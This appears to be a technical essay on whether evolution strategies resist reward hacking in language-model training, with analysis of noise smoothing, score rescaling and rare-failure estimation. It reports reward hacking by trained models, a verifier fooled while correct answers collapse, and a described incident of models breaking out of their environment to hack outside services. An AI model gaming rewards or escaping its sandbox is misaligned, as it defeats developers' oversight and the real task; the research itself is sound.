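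Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation that reaches a target number. During training, they also used HellaSwag to measure whether the model kept its earlier abilities. The Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times further than GRPO had. Evolution strategies changed nearly all the parameters, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

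Most of this movement is random. Dailey and colleagues split each update into a useful part, which follows the slope of the reward, and a part at right angles to it. The useful part has an expected length of α, regardless of the number of copies. The other part is about α√(d/N) long, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. They also note that the total drift found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a comparison of evolution strategies with GRPO, matches that of a random walk to within a few percent.

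So a low KL divergence on eight short questions does not mean that the model has barely changed, because its answers to those questions can stay similar while it loses skills on other tasks. Forgetting is different from reward hacking, but this much of it shows that the method does not generally keep the model close to the original.

Abdi and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method scores higher. Both teams trained Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown and got similar accuracy with evolution strategies, 15.2% and 16.8%. With GRPO, Abdi and colleagues reached 37.6%, while Qiu and colleagues reported at most 14.9%. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the GRPO baseline on the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.3% in the 2025 version to 13.0% in the revision, which added a different software library. Evolution strategies scored 14.4% on that model. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct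 use of evolution strategies on language models "ineffective and unstable". A comparison of hacking rates is presumably at least as sensitive to how well the baseline is set up, and nobody seems to have repeated the brevity test with a different baseline.

### How good the neighbours are

If hacked models fail under evolution strategies because they lack good neighbours, honest models that succeed should have good neighbours. Dailey and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the brevity test, measured this on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. They saved the model every 100 steps, perturbed it in 300 random directions at each of nine sizes, and scored every perturbed copy on 800 problems. On both tasks, the copies scored further below the trained model as the perturbations grew. On Sudoku, copies perturbed at the noise scale used in training ended up several standard deviations below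 the unperturbed model.

An honest solution can therefore score higher than its neighbours in nearly every direction, and evolution strategies will still find it. Training favours the place where the average score over the neighbours is highest, however far that average is below the score at the centre. This doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues, but their argument has to claim that a hack's neighbours score worse on average than an honest solution's neighbours, not just worse than the hack itself.

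Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, hold that plain evolution strategies tend towards sharp optima, contrary to the usual account. To counter this, they add a stage to each step. The program first moves the model a short way in the direction that lowers the reward, tests a new set of copies around that worse point, and applies the resulting update to the original model. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, this raised the average accuracy from 75.97% to 78.27%, about level with GRPO at 78.34%. A higher score is only indirect evidence about sharpness, but the extra stage would probably not help much if the ordinary method had already found the flattest good models.

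How much the program can learn about a neighbourhood from the scores also depends on the reward. In the brevity test, almost any change in an answer's length changes the score. Many real tasks instead have a pass-or-fail reward, so two copies with opposite perturbations can get exactly the same score, and the program can't determine from that pair which way to go. Cho and Han found that for a 7-billion-parameter model this happened about half the time with batches of 4 questions and 13% of the time with batches of 32.

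Their experiments concern accuracy, but the finding is also relevant to hacking. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a hack and an honest solution can both get full marks, so only their neighbours' scores can distinguish them. Small batches make that difference harder to detect. The brevity reward was an easy case in this respect.

### A case in which the false peaks were narrow

Researchers had averaged away false peaks long before anyone tried it on language models. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, a method for training simulated robots. A value network estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, the policy learns to favor actions that the value network overrates, much as a language model learns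 to favor answers that a judge overrates.

TD3 counters this partly with *target policy smoothing*. The value network learns from targets of the form

r + γQ(s′, π(s′) + ε).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, π(s′) is the action the policy would take there, Q is the estimated value, and γ is a discount slightly below one. The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5. Because of the noise, an action with a high estimate raises the target only if similar actions also have high estimates.

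Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by removing one component of TD3 at a time and running each version ten times for a million steps. Without the smoothing, the average score fell from about 3,300 to 2,400 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from about 4,570 to 4,030 on the two-legged Walker2d, and from about 9,530 to 8,990 on HalfCheetah. It hardly changed on the four-legged Ant. Another component, which takes the smaller of two value estimates, made a much larger difference on three of the four tasks.

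These scores are the real reward for the task, so the gains mean that the smoothing removed errors as well as lowering peaks. But the conditions favoured smoothing. An action in these tasks consists of three to eight numbers, and the false peaks came from a network's errors in fitting limited data, which tend to vary quickly between nearby actions. Neither condition necessarily holds for a language model that finds a loophole in its instructions.

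### Hacks that may survive perturbation

A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that evolution strategies would behave differently from reinforcement learning, because both estimate a slope of the expected reward and follow it. The commenter conceded that with a larger noise scale, evolution strategies climb a smoothed reward, which could favour wide basins. But they saw no reason why hacks should be more "brittle" than other strategies, because whether something is a hack depends on what the designers wanted, and neither the model nor the reward function contains that information. It would be surprising if the distinction between hacks and other strategies matched a simple geometric property such as sensitivity to perturbation.

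That seems right in principle. Hacks could still be narrower on average, for instance because many of them depend on one exact string, but this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of hack.

Another comment in the exchange imagines 1,000 copies, of which one hacks and scores 100 while the rest score 1. The update would point mostly towards the hacked copy, so repeated steps might end there. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, a lone hacker among 30 copies would pull the model about 9% of the way towards itself, however high its score, because scores are measured in standard deviations. If the hack occupies a tiny region, the next 30 copies will almost certainly miss it and the pull will disappear. If it occupies everything beyond some threshold in one direction, more copies will land inside it with each step.

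Some hacks are idiosyncratic, like the exact sequence of odd moves by which a program runs up points in an old video game. Others are general policies that work on many tasks, and these have caused the recent trouble. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, models received a task they couldn't complete because the necessary files were missing. They broke out of their closed environment and hacked into outside services that might have had the answers. Looking for the answers elsewhere doesn't depend on one exact string. If one route fails, another may work, and a slightly perturbed model could presumably still try.

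A hack can also spread to questions that the model never saw in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses raised an automatic checker's acceptance rate on test answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs. A second starting model went from 31.2% correct to 0.5%.

The first of these models was already hacking in 56.2% of its answers before GRPO began. Slightly perturbed copies of a model that hacks this often probably hack too, and the copies that hack more will score higher, so evolution strategies would move towards them. Nobody has run that experiment, and a hack that works on many questions could in theory still depend on finely tuned parameters. But *Neural Thickets* found that models good at particular tasks are common in the neighbourhood of a pretrained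 model, so when the reward is flawed, models good at exploiting it may be common there too.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, found a level path from honest behaviour to a hack in a small grid version of the boat race. The proxy gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile clockwise, so a boat can collect points for ever by stepping on and off a single tile. They trained ten policies on the true objective, progress around the track, and all ten followed the track.

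Huang and colleagues then changed each policy's parameters in small steps. At each step, they considered directions that would hardly change the proxy return and chose those that altered the policy's behaviour most. Three of the ten policies ended up stepping on and off one tile, with no net progress. Those hacks were not isolated peaks, because a path with a high proxy return led to them from an honest policy. However, the path followed a few directions chosen to produce unusual behaviour, so it does not show that the hack is wide in random directions. The other seven policies never reached it.

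Averaging could favour a hack over honest work. A hack that gives the same meaningless reply to every prompt might survive noise in the parameters, much as the perturbed Atari networks of Salimans and colleagues tended to repeat one action, whereas solving a Sudoku puzzle correctly depends on many parameters being right. Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking model and an honest one both score 0.95, but perturbed copies average 0.93 for the hacking model and 0.80 for the honest one. Evolution strategies would then favour the hack, while a method that scored only the unperturbed models would rank the two equally.

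Other evidence suggests that hacks are narrow. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces the hacking of image-scoring models to sharp regions of the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues penalise steep slopes for a related reason. In the work on images, training follows the scoring model's own slopes, which makes its small flaws easy to find. Hacks may therefore be narrow when a learned model judges images, but not when a language model discovers where the answers are.

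### The measurement that would settle it

The sceptical commenter on LessWrong also proposed a test that plots the reward against the amount of noise around hacked solutions, to see whether the curve differs from the one elsewhere. Dailey and colleagues have in effect drawn one of these curves, for models that were solving the puzzles honestly. Drawing the other requires a hacked model with the same starting point, a similar proxy score and a similar amount of training. The training method should also match, because models trained with evolution strategies may respond to noise differently from models trained with GRPO.

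A researcher would perturb both models in the same way and record the proxy reward and the true reward at each noise size. If the proxy falls faster around the hack than around the honest model, averaging favours the honest model beyond some noise scale, which can be read roughly from the plot. If it falls more slowly, more noise increases the hack's advantage. The result could easily differ between a nonsense symbol, a fooled checker and a break-in, so the researcher would need to test more than one hack. Small models would need a moderate amount of compute, since nine sizes, 300 directions and 800 problems come to about 2.2 million answers for each model.

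As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison for language models. The boat-race experiment comes closest, but it used chosen directions instead of random ones.

A second experiment could separate the two explanations for the brevity result. It would start evolution strategies from one of the hacked GRPO models and leave the reward unchanged. If the hack is narrow enough for averaging to flatten it, the model should move away from it and begin to answer in words again. If the model keeps producing symbols, evolution strategies avoided the hack in the original test only because training never reached it.

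## How an average can hide a rare disaster

Averaging the reward over perturbed copies of a model gives little influence to any behavior that few copies can reach. The noise is added to limit the influence of hacks in this way, but it does the same for disasters, which can still happen once people use the model. A rare disaster might hardly change even an exact average. In practice, the program estimates the average from a few dozen copies, and most of these small samples don't include the disaster at all.

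### What a good average leaves open

Suppose rewards run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for perfect work, and the exact average over perturbed copies of a policy is 0.999. At most 0.1% of the copies can then score 0, because any more would pull the average lower. This limit applies to the copies as a group. The unperturbed policy could still score 0, because it is a single point and has no weight in the average. Something like this happened in the Donut, where evolution strategies settled in the middle of the hole.

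With many parameters, a disaster can fill a whole region around the policy, rather than a single point, and still barely change the average reward. In 100 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian perturbations have a length close to 10σ, and fewer than one in ten trillion are shorter than 5σ. If every policy within 5σ of the centre were a disaster, the average reward would fall by less than 10⁻¹³. Yet developers usually deploy the policy at the centre, without noise.

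A rare disaster can still lower the exact average substantially if its penalty is large enough, but many rewards have a lowest possible score. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a harmless mistake and a lethal answer both score 0, so one lethal answer in a thousand lowers the average only as much as one harmless mistake in a thousand.

### Most perturbed points are close to a failure

A low failure rate may seem to mean that failures are far away. In many dimensions it means nothing of the kind, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, pointed out for image classifiers. They used a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let μ be the fraction of perturbed points that fail, and suppose it is below one half. Then at least half of all perturbed points lie within a distance of

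σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of a failure. Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a draw from a bell curve exceeds with probability μ.

| Share of perturbed points that fail | At least half lie this close to a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ |

The theorem relies on the fact that, among all failure regions that noise hits with probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest perturbed points nearby. For a half-space, only movement towards or away from the boundary matters, and this movement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The boundary therefore lies σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the centre of the noise, and half of the perturbed points lie within that distance of the half-space. At least half of them lie within the same distance of any other failure region that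 noise hits with probability μ.

The noise gets longer as the number of dimensions grows, but the distances in the table stay the same. In 10,000 dimensions, noise moves a point about 100σ. If one perturbed point in a million fails, at least half of all perturbed points are within 4.75σ of a failure, which is about a twentieth of the distance the noise moved them. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states the general form of the theorem, which covers other fractions. At the same failure rate, 99% of perturbed points are within about 7.1σ of a failure.

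Ford and colleagues give an example with small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves such an image by about 5.5. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. This distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. They calculate that with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

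The theorem covers the perturbed points and doesn't give the distance from the unperturbed point to its nearest failure. The 0.23 above depends on the classifier being linear. Ford and colleagues found that this assumption held fairly well in real networks for most images. In one case, noise moved a picture by about 31, and a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The linear model predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and a deliberate search found one at 0.189. Another search, which accepted any wrong answer, found an error at 0.024.

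The same theorem applies to a policy's parameters, since it makes no assumption about what counts as a failure. It implies that Gaussian noise is a weak test of how well a policy withstands changes that aren't random. The noise moves the parameters in thousands of directions at once and almost never moves them 5σ in one particular direction. An attacker looking for a failure, or a later round of training that raises some other score, could easily move them that far.

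### Small regions lose the vote

The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues return the most common answer across many noisy copies of an image. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a class occupies a small region of the space of images, the region in which it wins the vote shrinks as σ grows and eventually disappears.

They prove that if the region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions and there are c classes, the region vanishes by the time σ exceeds R√(c/d). With two classes, the region's class has its best chance at the centre of the ball, and even there it wins only if at least half of the noisy copies stay inside. The copies land about σ√d from the centre, so in many dimensions a fairly small σ puts most of them outside. A ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty.

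Mohapatra and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained each network on images with the same scale of noise as they used in the vote.

| Noise scale σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

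The classifier recognised 67% of cats at σ = 0.12 but only 22% at σ = 1.00, where it still recognised 68% of ships. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a moderate decline and not know that the classifier now missed most cats.

Training on noisy images had already reduced the effect. Without that training, a vote at σ = 0.5 got 98% of the images in one class right and none in most of the others. At σ = 0.25, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%, but using fifty copies lowered it to 48%.

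For a safety classifier, the class that vanishes could be "dangerous". If a small set of dangerous instructions lies among safe ones, most noisy copies of a dangerous instruction are safe, so the majority vote labels it "safe". The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove doesn't prevent this, because a wrong label can be stable too.

Unlike an average reward, a vote ignores how bad the danger is, so it is the better comparison for a pass-or-fail reward and for any system that acts on whether a score is above a threshold.

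### Similar averages, different lower tails

Researchers have seen averages hide failures in trained policies as well as in image classes. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied simulated robots controlled by neural networks. They collected 200 policies from each of three common methods, at different stages of training. They applied one more training update, chosen at random, to each policy and measured the total reward, or return, of the result. They repeated this 1,000 times from each starting policy to get a distribution of returns around it.

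Policies with similar average returns had very different distributions of returns. Some gave nearly the same return after every update, while others usually did well but sometimes collapsed. Rahn and colleagues count a return as a collapse if it is less than half the most common return. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates led to a collapse.

In an invented example, one policy always scores 3,000, and another scores 3,300 nine times out of ten and 300 otherwise. Both average 3,000, so a method that maximises the average would not favour the steady one. If the fragile policy scored 3,310 on its good runs, the method would select it.

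Rahn and colleagues found a similar pair among policies for Hopper, the one-legged robot. The fragile policy moved with a curved gait that often led to a fall, while the stable one stayed upright but was sometimes slower.

The failures came suddenly. Rahn and colleagues paired a successful and a failing policy from the same neighbourhood and compared the reward each had collected at each moment. In nearly all the pairs, the two earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing policy made a misstep, so a test that covered only the first part of a run would have missed the problem. After the misstep, the two-legged Walker2d fell over, which ended the run. HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned very little, though it sometimes recovered.

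The perturbations here were training updates instead of Gaussian noise, so the 10% figure doesn't carry over to any particular σ. Still, the study found pits next to good policies in landscapes that nobody had designed to contain them. It also found that the straight line between a fragile policy and a stable one from the same training run usually crossed no region of low return, though ordinary training didn't follow that line. Rahn and colleagues could steer training towards more stable policies by rejecting updates that worsened the lower tail of returns.

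### Thirty copies at a time

So far we have assumed that the average is exact. Qiu and colleagues estimate it by perturbing a language model 30 times at each step. If a share p of all possible perturbed copies land in a pit, the chance that none of the 30 does is (1 − p)³⁰.

| Share of copies that land in the pit | Chance that one step misses it | Chance that 1,000 steps all miss it |
|---|---|---|
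| 10% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 74% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 97% | About 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 5% |
| One in a million | 99.997% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the model stays equally close to the pit for all 1,000 steps, the length of the runs in the brevity test. Earlier work on evolution strategies used 10,000 copies or more, and with that many, all of them would miss a 0.1% pit in only about one step in 20,000.

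An estimate that misses the pit at most steps can still be right on average. Suppose that 0.1% of copies land in a pit that lowers their score by 1,000 points, which lowers the exact average by 1. In 97% of steps, the estimate shows no loss. In nearly all of the remaining 3%, one copy falls in and the estimated average drops by 33. Over many steps the mean loss is still 1, because the occasional large drops make up for the steps that show no loss. This works only if the program uses the scores as they are.

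### How rescaling removes the depth

Qiu and colleagues instead rescale the 30 scores at each step to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps rewards comparable across tasks, but it also caps the influence of any one copy.

To see where the ceiling lies, suppose that N − 1 copies all score the same and one copy falls into a pit and scores L less. The mean drops by L/N. The unlucky copy is then L(N − 1)/N below the mean, and each of the others is L/N above it. The standard deviation works out at L√(N − 1)/N. Dividing by it gives the unlucky copy a rescaled score of

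Z = −[L(N − 1)/N] ÷ [L√(N − 1)/N] = −√(N − 1).

L has cancelled. With 30 copies the rescaled score is about −5.4, whether the copy lost a thousand points or a billion.

No other set of scores gives a copy a more extreme rescaled score. The rescaled scores add up to zero and their squares add up to N. If one of them is −z, the other N − 1 must add up to z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(N − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(N − 1) can't exceed N, which means z can't exceed √(N − 1).

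In real training the other 29 scores differ a little. The next table measures the loss in units of their ordinary spread.

| Loss of one copy, in ordinary spreads | Its rescaled score | Rescaled spread of the other 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −3.6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −4.7 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −5.38 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | −5.39 | 0.006 |
| One billion | −5.39 | Practically zero |

A loss ten times the ordinary spread already has almost 90% of the greatest possible effect. Beyond that, a worse disaster mainly erases the differences among the other copies, so for that one step the program learns almost nothing about which did better.

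Another invented example shows what this does to training. A policy is climbing a steady slope towards the edge of a cliff. The reward rises by 1 for every σ of progress, and any copy that goes over the edge loses L points. The exact average stops rising where Lφ(t) = 1. Here t is the distance to the edge in units of σ, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A larger L keeps the policy further back:

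- With L = 1,000, the policy stops about 3.5σ from the edge, where one copy in 3,700 goes over.
- With L = one billion, it stops about 6.3σ from the edge, where one copy in six billion goes over.

With 30 copies and rescaled scores, the expected update reverses direction only about 1.8σ from the edge. At that distance, about 3.5% of copies go over it, or roughly one per step. If no copy goes over, the update keeps pointing toward higher reward. When one does, it pushes the update back by the same amount whether the loss is a thousand or a billion, so the reversal happens at the same distance for both.

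The ceiling also applies to exploits, so a single copy among 30 that hacks the reward can't dominate the training, however high its score. Like averaging, rescaling treats high and low scores alike, so it helps protect training from rare, enormous false rewards but also makes it less sensitive to rare, enormous losses.

Other common procedures have a similar effect. Salimans and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks, so the worst copy gets the lowest rank whether it came last by one point or by a billion. GRPO in its usual form rescales scores within each group of answers, so in a group of eight no rescaled score can be further from zero than √7, or about 2.6. This limit grows slowly with the size of the group, and with 10,000 answers it would still be only about 100.

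### Looking for failures on purpose

If random perturbations rarely land in a pit, developers can search for it directly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues made an early case for this with trained agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They point out that random testing needs at least about n runs to give confidence that a policy fails less often than once in n runs. If one accident by a self-driving car outweighed the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a manufacturer would have to test the car for at least that many miles.

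One agent was trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After training, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have to run more random episodes than the agent trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. Their program then drew many starting positions, picked the one with the highest predicted risk, ran the agent from there, and repeated this until the agent fell.

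The search typically found a fall within 33 episodes. It took six minutes, or a little over an hour including training the predictor, while random testing would have taken about three days. On a driving simulator, where the failure was hitting a wall, the search cut the typical number of episodes needed to find a failure from about 1,000 to 5.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so those 36 could not be ranked, even though the versions were not equally safe. With the predictor's help, the researchers could pick a version that fell less than a third as often as the one random testing would be expected to pick. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as it did earlier in training. If training had introduced an entirely new kind of failure, the predictor could easily miss it.

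The predictor also helped to estimate how often the agent fell, through *importance sampling*, which draws failures more often than they would occur naturally and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. In principle this works for Gaussian noise too. Suppose the failures lie beyond a flat boundary 4.75σ away. Ordinary noise reaches them about once in a million draws, and noise centred on the boundary reaches them half the time, but it is hard to know which way to move the centre.

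### Rare answers from language models

Language models have a further source of rare failures, because they usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

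In the work of Qiu and colleagues, every perturbed copy outputs the most probable token at each step. A harmful answer that appears only under random sampling would therefore not affect the scores, unless a perturbation made it the most probable answer. Users of the trained model may well sample, however, and so could encounter it.

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how probable it was under the original model. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. With direct sampling, 500 answers would have a 5% chance of including at least one such failure.

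They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Safety can therefore vary sharply between similar wordings, so testing one does not reliably predict how the model will respond to another.

*Weighted ensemble* sampling doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulations. The original model starts many answers at once, all with equal weight. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour, judging partly by the model's internal activations. It copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. At the end, it adds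 up the weights of the answers that show the behaviour.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, although bad groups make it noisier. The program can thus spend most of its effort on rare cases without exaggerating how common they are. Efficient sampling matters because direct sampling may need around a million answers to measure a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, and even rarer behaviours matter for a popular chatbot. If it handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times.

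### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

These methods can measure a failure only after finding it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict failures that haven't yet appeared. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero, and the highest values tend to grow predictably as the number of queries increases.

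Some queries are more likely than others to produce a rare behaviour. The logarithm of the highest probability may shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries would probably not show the behaviour, but it would contain enough information to predict it.

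Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. In one set of forecasts, they took 900 queries asking how to make dangerous substances and predicted the worst of 90,000 such queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

A simpler method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to log-transformed data from all the test queries, so it relies mostly on the ordinary ones. It underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for the method based on the ten highest values. In predicting how often a query would be highly likely to produce the behaviour, the simpler method was typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, and the other by a factor of about six. Ordinary queries were a poor guide to the extremes, even though the simpler method used their spread as well as their average.

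The forecasts depend on only ten values, so a different test set can change them. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, which is false for an attacker who adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would span six.

They also discuss using an optimiser to search for the worst prompt, as Ford and colleagues did with images. This can find failures so rare that no user would meet them, and it can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place. A forecast better estimates how often a failure will happen, while a search gives developers an actual example to study.

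These methods, like noise, can't reveal a catastrophe that nobody thought to score. Measuring a failure rate also doesn't lower it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which adapts a related technique from particle simulation, describes its method as diagnostic rather than defensive. Uesato and colleagues suggest training on the failures that a search finds. A starting position that leads to a fall once in 110,000 random episodes could then appear in every training batch, even a small one.

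## Whether one noise scale can remove exploits and still show dangers

A single noise scale can remove exploits and still show dangers, but only on some reward landscapes. Averaging shrinks an exploit's peak and a catastrophe's pit by the same fraction if they have the same shape. However, the smoothed peak attracts the policy only if it is still higher than everything else on the landscape, while the smoothed pit repels the policy as long as it lowers the reward relative to its surroundings. Some scales may therefore remove the exploit and keep the pit visible, but whether any do depends on the widths of the landscape's features, which the designer usually doesn't know.

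### A hill, an exploit and a pit

Take an invented landscape with one dimension and three Gaussian bumps:

- a hill of height 10 and width 5, which stands for honest work;
- an exploit of height 30 and width 0.1, a hundred units away;
- a pit of depth 50 and width 0.1, exactly at the top of the hill.

The proxy includes the pit, so the raw reward at the summit is −40. The best honest position is 0.43 from the summit, just outside the pit, with a raw reward of 9.96. The attenuation formula for Gaussian bumps gives the smoothed landscape at any noise scale.

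| σ | Smoothed height of the exploit | Best smoothed value on the hill | Highest smoothed point on the map | Raw reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10.0 | On the exploit | 30 |
| 0.1 | 21.2 | 9.9 | On the exploit | 30 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 9.7 | On the hill, 1.1 from the pit | 9.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 8.5 | On the hill, 2.3 from the pit | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.2 | On the hill, 2.5 from the pit | 8.8 |
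| 2.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 | On the hill, 0.5 from the pit | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 6.9 | In the middle of the pit | −40 |

The exploit stops having the highest smoothed reward at σ = 0.29, and the point that maximises smoothed reward reaches the centre of the pit at σ = 2.62. Any scale between these two works, so the largest usable scale is about nine times the smallest. At σ = 1 the policy stands 2.3 from the pit, farther than it needs to be, and the extra distance lowers its reward by about one point.

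At σ = 3 the smoothed hill is 8.6 high and the smoothed pit only 1.7 deep. The difference, 6.9, is the highest value anywhere on the smoothed map, so the policy settles where the raw reward is −40. (A rule that took the lowest nearby reward instead of the mean would avoid both the exploit and the pit here.)

The change is abrupt. At σ = 2.6 the policy is still five pit widths from the centre, and its raw reward is higher than at σ = 2. A designer who raised the noise in steps and checked the raw reward at each step would see it rise from 8.8 to 9.9 just before it collapsed.

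If the exploit is widened from 0.1 to 1 and nothing else changes, the hill's averaged reward exceeds the exploit's only above σ = 4.7. The best point on the hill is already inside the pit at much smaller σ, so every σ puts the policy either on the exploit or in the pit. No usable σ remains once the exploit is about 0.62 wide. Narrowing the pit can also eliminate the usable range, but a pit of depth 50 would have to shrink to a width of about 0.0002.

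These thresholds describe which point is highest, but a policy that starts on the hill and climbs might never reach a distant exploit. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed a similar landscape, with a narrow Gaussian reward around a target action and a broad penalty for effort. The square of the target's effective width is the sum of the squares of its actual width and the action noise. Without the effort penalty, learning time grows roughly as exp(D²/2), where D is the starting distance from the target in effective widths. With the penalty, the agent can settle for doing almost nothing, which they call "quitting".

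In their task, reaching the real goal is a narrow peak in the reward and giving up is a broad optimum, so averaging over enough noise would remove that peak and leave giving up as the optimum.

### The two conditions in many dimensions

Let the hill have height h and width W, the exploit height E, and the pit depth D. Suppose that the exploit and the pit have the same width w in all d dimensions. The exploit loses if

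E·(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2) < h·(W²/(W² + σ²))^(d/2).

This compares the two smoothed heights. It ignores the small amount of reward that the policy gives up by standing away from the pit.

The policy stays out of the middle of the pit if

D·(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2) / (w² + σ²) > h·(W²/(W² + σ²))^(d/2) / (W² + σ²).

Each side is a smoothed height divided by a squared width, which is the curvature at the centre of a Gaussian bump. If the pit curves upwards more sharply than the hill curves downwards, the centre is a low point and the policy moves away from it. Otherwise the centre is the top of the smoothed hill.

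If the noise is much smaller than the hill, some σ satisfies both conditions whenever

(w/W)²·(E/h)^(2/d) < D/E.

In the example the left side is 0.0036 and the right side is 1.67, so the pit could be more than 400 times shallower before the range of usable noise scales disappeared. Equal widths are the favorable case, because the top of a broad hill is nearly flat, so even a faint dent moves the summit.

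The range shifts towards smaller noise as dimensions are added. With the same heights and widths as before:

| Dimensions | Exploit loses above σ = | Policy enters the pit above σ = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

A noise scale of 1 is well within the usable range in one dimension, barely within it in two, and far above it in ten. The ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end also falls, from nine in one dimension to three in a hundred dimensions.

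The problem can be worse when the pit and the exploit have different shapes. Suppose there are twenty dimensions, the pit has width 0.1 in all of them, and the exploit has width 0.1 in only two and width 5 in the rest. The exploit then has the highest averaged reward until σ reaches 0.14, but from σ = 0.12 upward the policy's best point on the hill is inside the pit, so no scale avoids both. If the two shapes are swapped, every scale from about 0.03 to 1.1 works.

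### Choosing a scale without knowing the widths

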